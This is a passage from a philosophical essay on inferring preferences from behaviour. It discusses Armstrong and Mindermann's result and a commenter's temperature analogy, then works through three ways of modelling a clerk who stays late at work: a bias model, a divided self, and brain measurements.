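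Armstrong thinks that having preferences is a matter of how an observer interprets someone, and that the interpretation feels natural only because nearly all of us share it. He doesn't take that agreement as evidence of an independent fact. A commenter, Veedrac, objected that anyone who says Veedrac doesn't prefer a happy life to one of pure agony is wrong about the world. Veedrac compared preferences with temperature. We can choose a scale on which hotter things get lower numbers, but the choice of scale doesn't change which of two rooms is hotter.

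The comparison is fair only if something other than the scale settles the matter. Heat flow does this for temperature, because heat moves from the hotter room to the cooler one. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that behaviour alone can't settle the matter for preferences. Veedrac relies instead on how happiness and agony feel, which may well settle it for the person who feels them. But an observer who uses those feelings as evidence still has to assume that the clerk's feelings resemble his own.

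If the colleagues agree that someone would rather not stay when she gladly leaves as soon as nobody will penalise her, they are mostly agreeing about what "would rather" means. Their agreement is about as good as evidence on that can be, because shared use gives the phrase its meaning. But they could all be wrong that this particular clerk would leave gladly, and their agreement about her counts for more if they have seen her in different circumstances.

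This also limits how much of the everyday picture a method for finding preferences needs to include. In *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong suggests that such a method can assume a good deal about how humans work, because its answers about anything else don't matter. A method that worked for the clerk would be acceptable even if it gave wrong answers about thunderstorms.

### Three revisions of the clerk's model

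In the fear model, the clerk would rather be at home but stays because she thinks there is a 90% chance she will be penalized if she leaves first. Her friend could revise this model a little or a lot.

Suppose her friend asks her over breakfast how likely a penalty is, and she says 10%. By evening, with her colleagues watching, she acts as though it were 90%. He adds to his model a bias that makes her exaggerate the danger when other people are present. The model still gives her a single set of wants, unchanged. She would go home if she acted on her breakfast estimate, so he can help by reminding her of it at six o'clock. The revised model drops the assumption that she always does what she would think best if she considered the facts calmly, but few people believed that. The friend has to assume that her breakfast estimate is the better one. If she is bothered by the looks she gets on her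 way out rather than by the penalty, he has mistaken one of her wants for an error.

The bias may not explain everything the clerk does. Perhaps she accepts invitations at lunch and cancels them at five, or puts on her coat and takes it off again. The friend might then divide her into a homebody, who prefers home by 6 units, and a worrier, who prefers the office by 8. This model still has beliefs and wants, and it sounds familiar, since people often say that part of them wants to go home. But it no longer gives a single answer about what the clerk wants, because the answer depends on how much each part counts. If both count equally, the office wins by 4 to 3. If the homebody counts for 60% and the worrier for 40%, home wins by 3.6 to 3.2.

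Watching her may show her friend which part usually gets its way, but it won't tell him which part to help, because the worried part may win every evening and still be the one she would like to be rid of. She might be able to settle this by saying which part speaks for her, though given the experiments with faces, he should ask more than once, preferably before she has chosen. If she can't say, he could still help her without knowing which part should win, by looking for something that suits both, such as an evening when the whole office leaves at six.

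The most drastic revision replaces her wants with measurements of her brain. Suppose a model with thousands of these measurements predicts to the minute when she will leave, in any circumstances. The friend could then answer every question about what she would do, and might learn how to get her out of the building by six. Whether he could also say what she wants depends on how the measurements relate to the everyday picture. Some combination of them might rise when she looks forward to an evening at home, fall when her plans go wrong, and lead her to leave when she thinks it's safe. He could then reasonably call that combination her wish to be at home, and he would have lost little except the old vocabulary.

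There may be no such combination. Stich and two co-authors described networks that store all their memories across the same connections. In everyday terms, it makes sense to ask whether a detective suspected the butler because he knew the hotel was closed or because he knew the train wasn't running. For these networks there may be no answer, because neither belief is held in a separate part. If wants work like this too, it may make no sense to ask whether the clerk left to see her sister or to have her supper. From his model, the friend would know how to move her from one place to another, but not whether he was doing her a favour.

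Churchland expects that people will find better standards for how to think and live once neuroscience has given them better concepts. In one of his scenarios, people learn to describe themselves in the new theory's language and stop talking about beliefs and desires, even in everyday conversation. If the clerk did that, she could use the new language to tell her friend which of her states she wanted more of, or to express whatever had replaced wanting. He could help her again, even though the model would look nothing like today's picture of people. But if only the scientists had learned the new language, she couldn't object to what they said about her, and her friend would do better to keep asking whether she would like to come to dinner.
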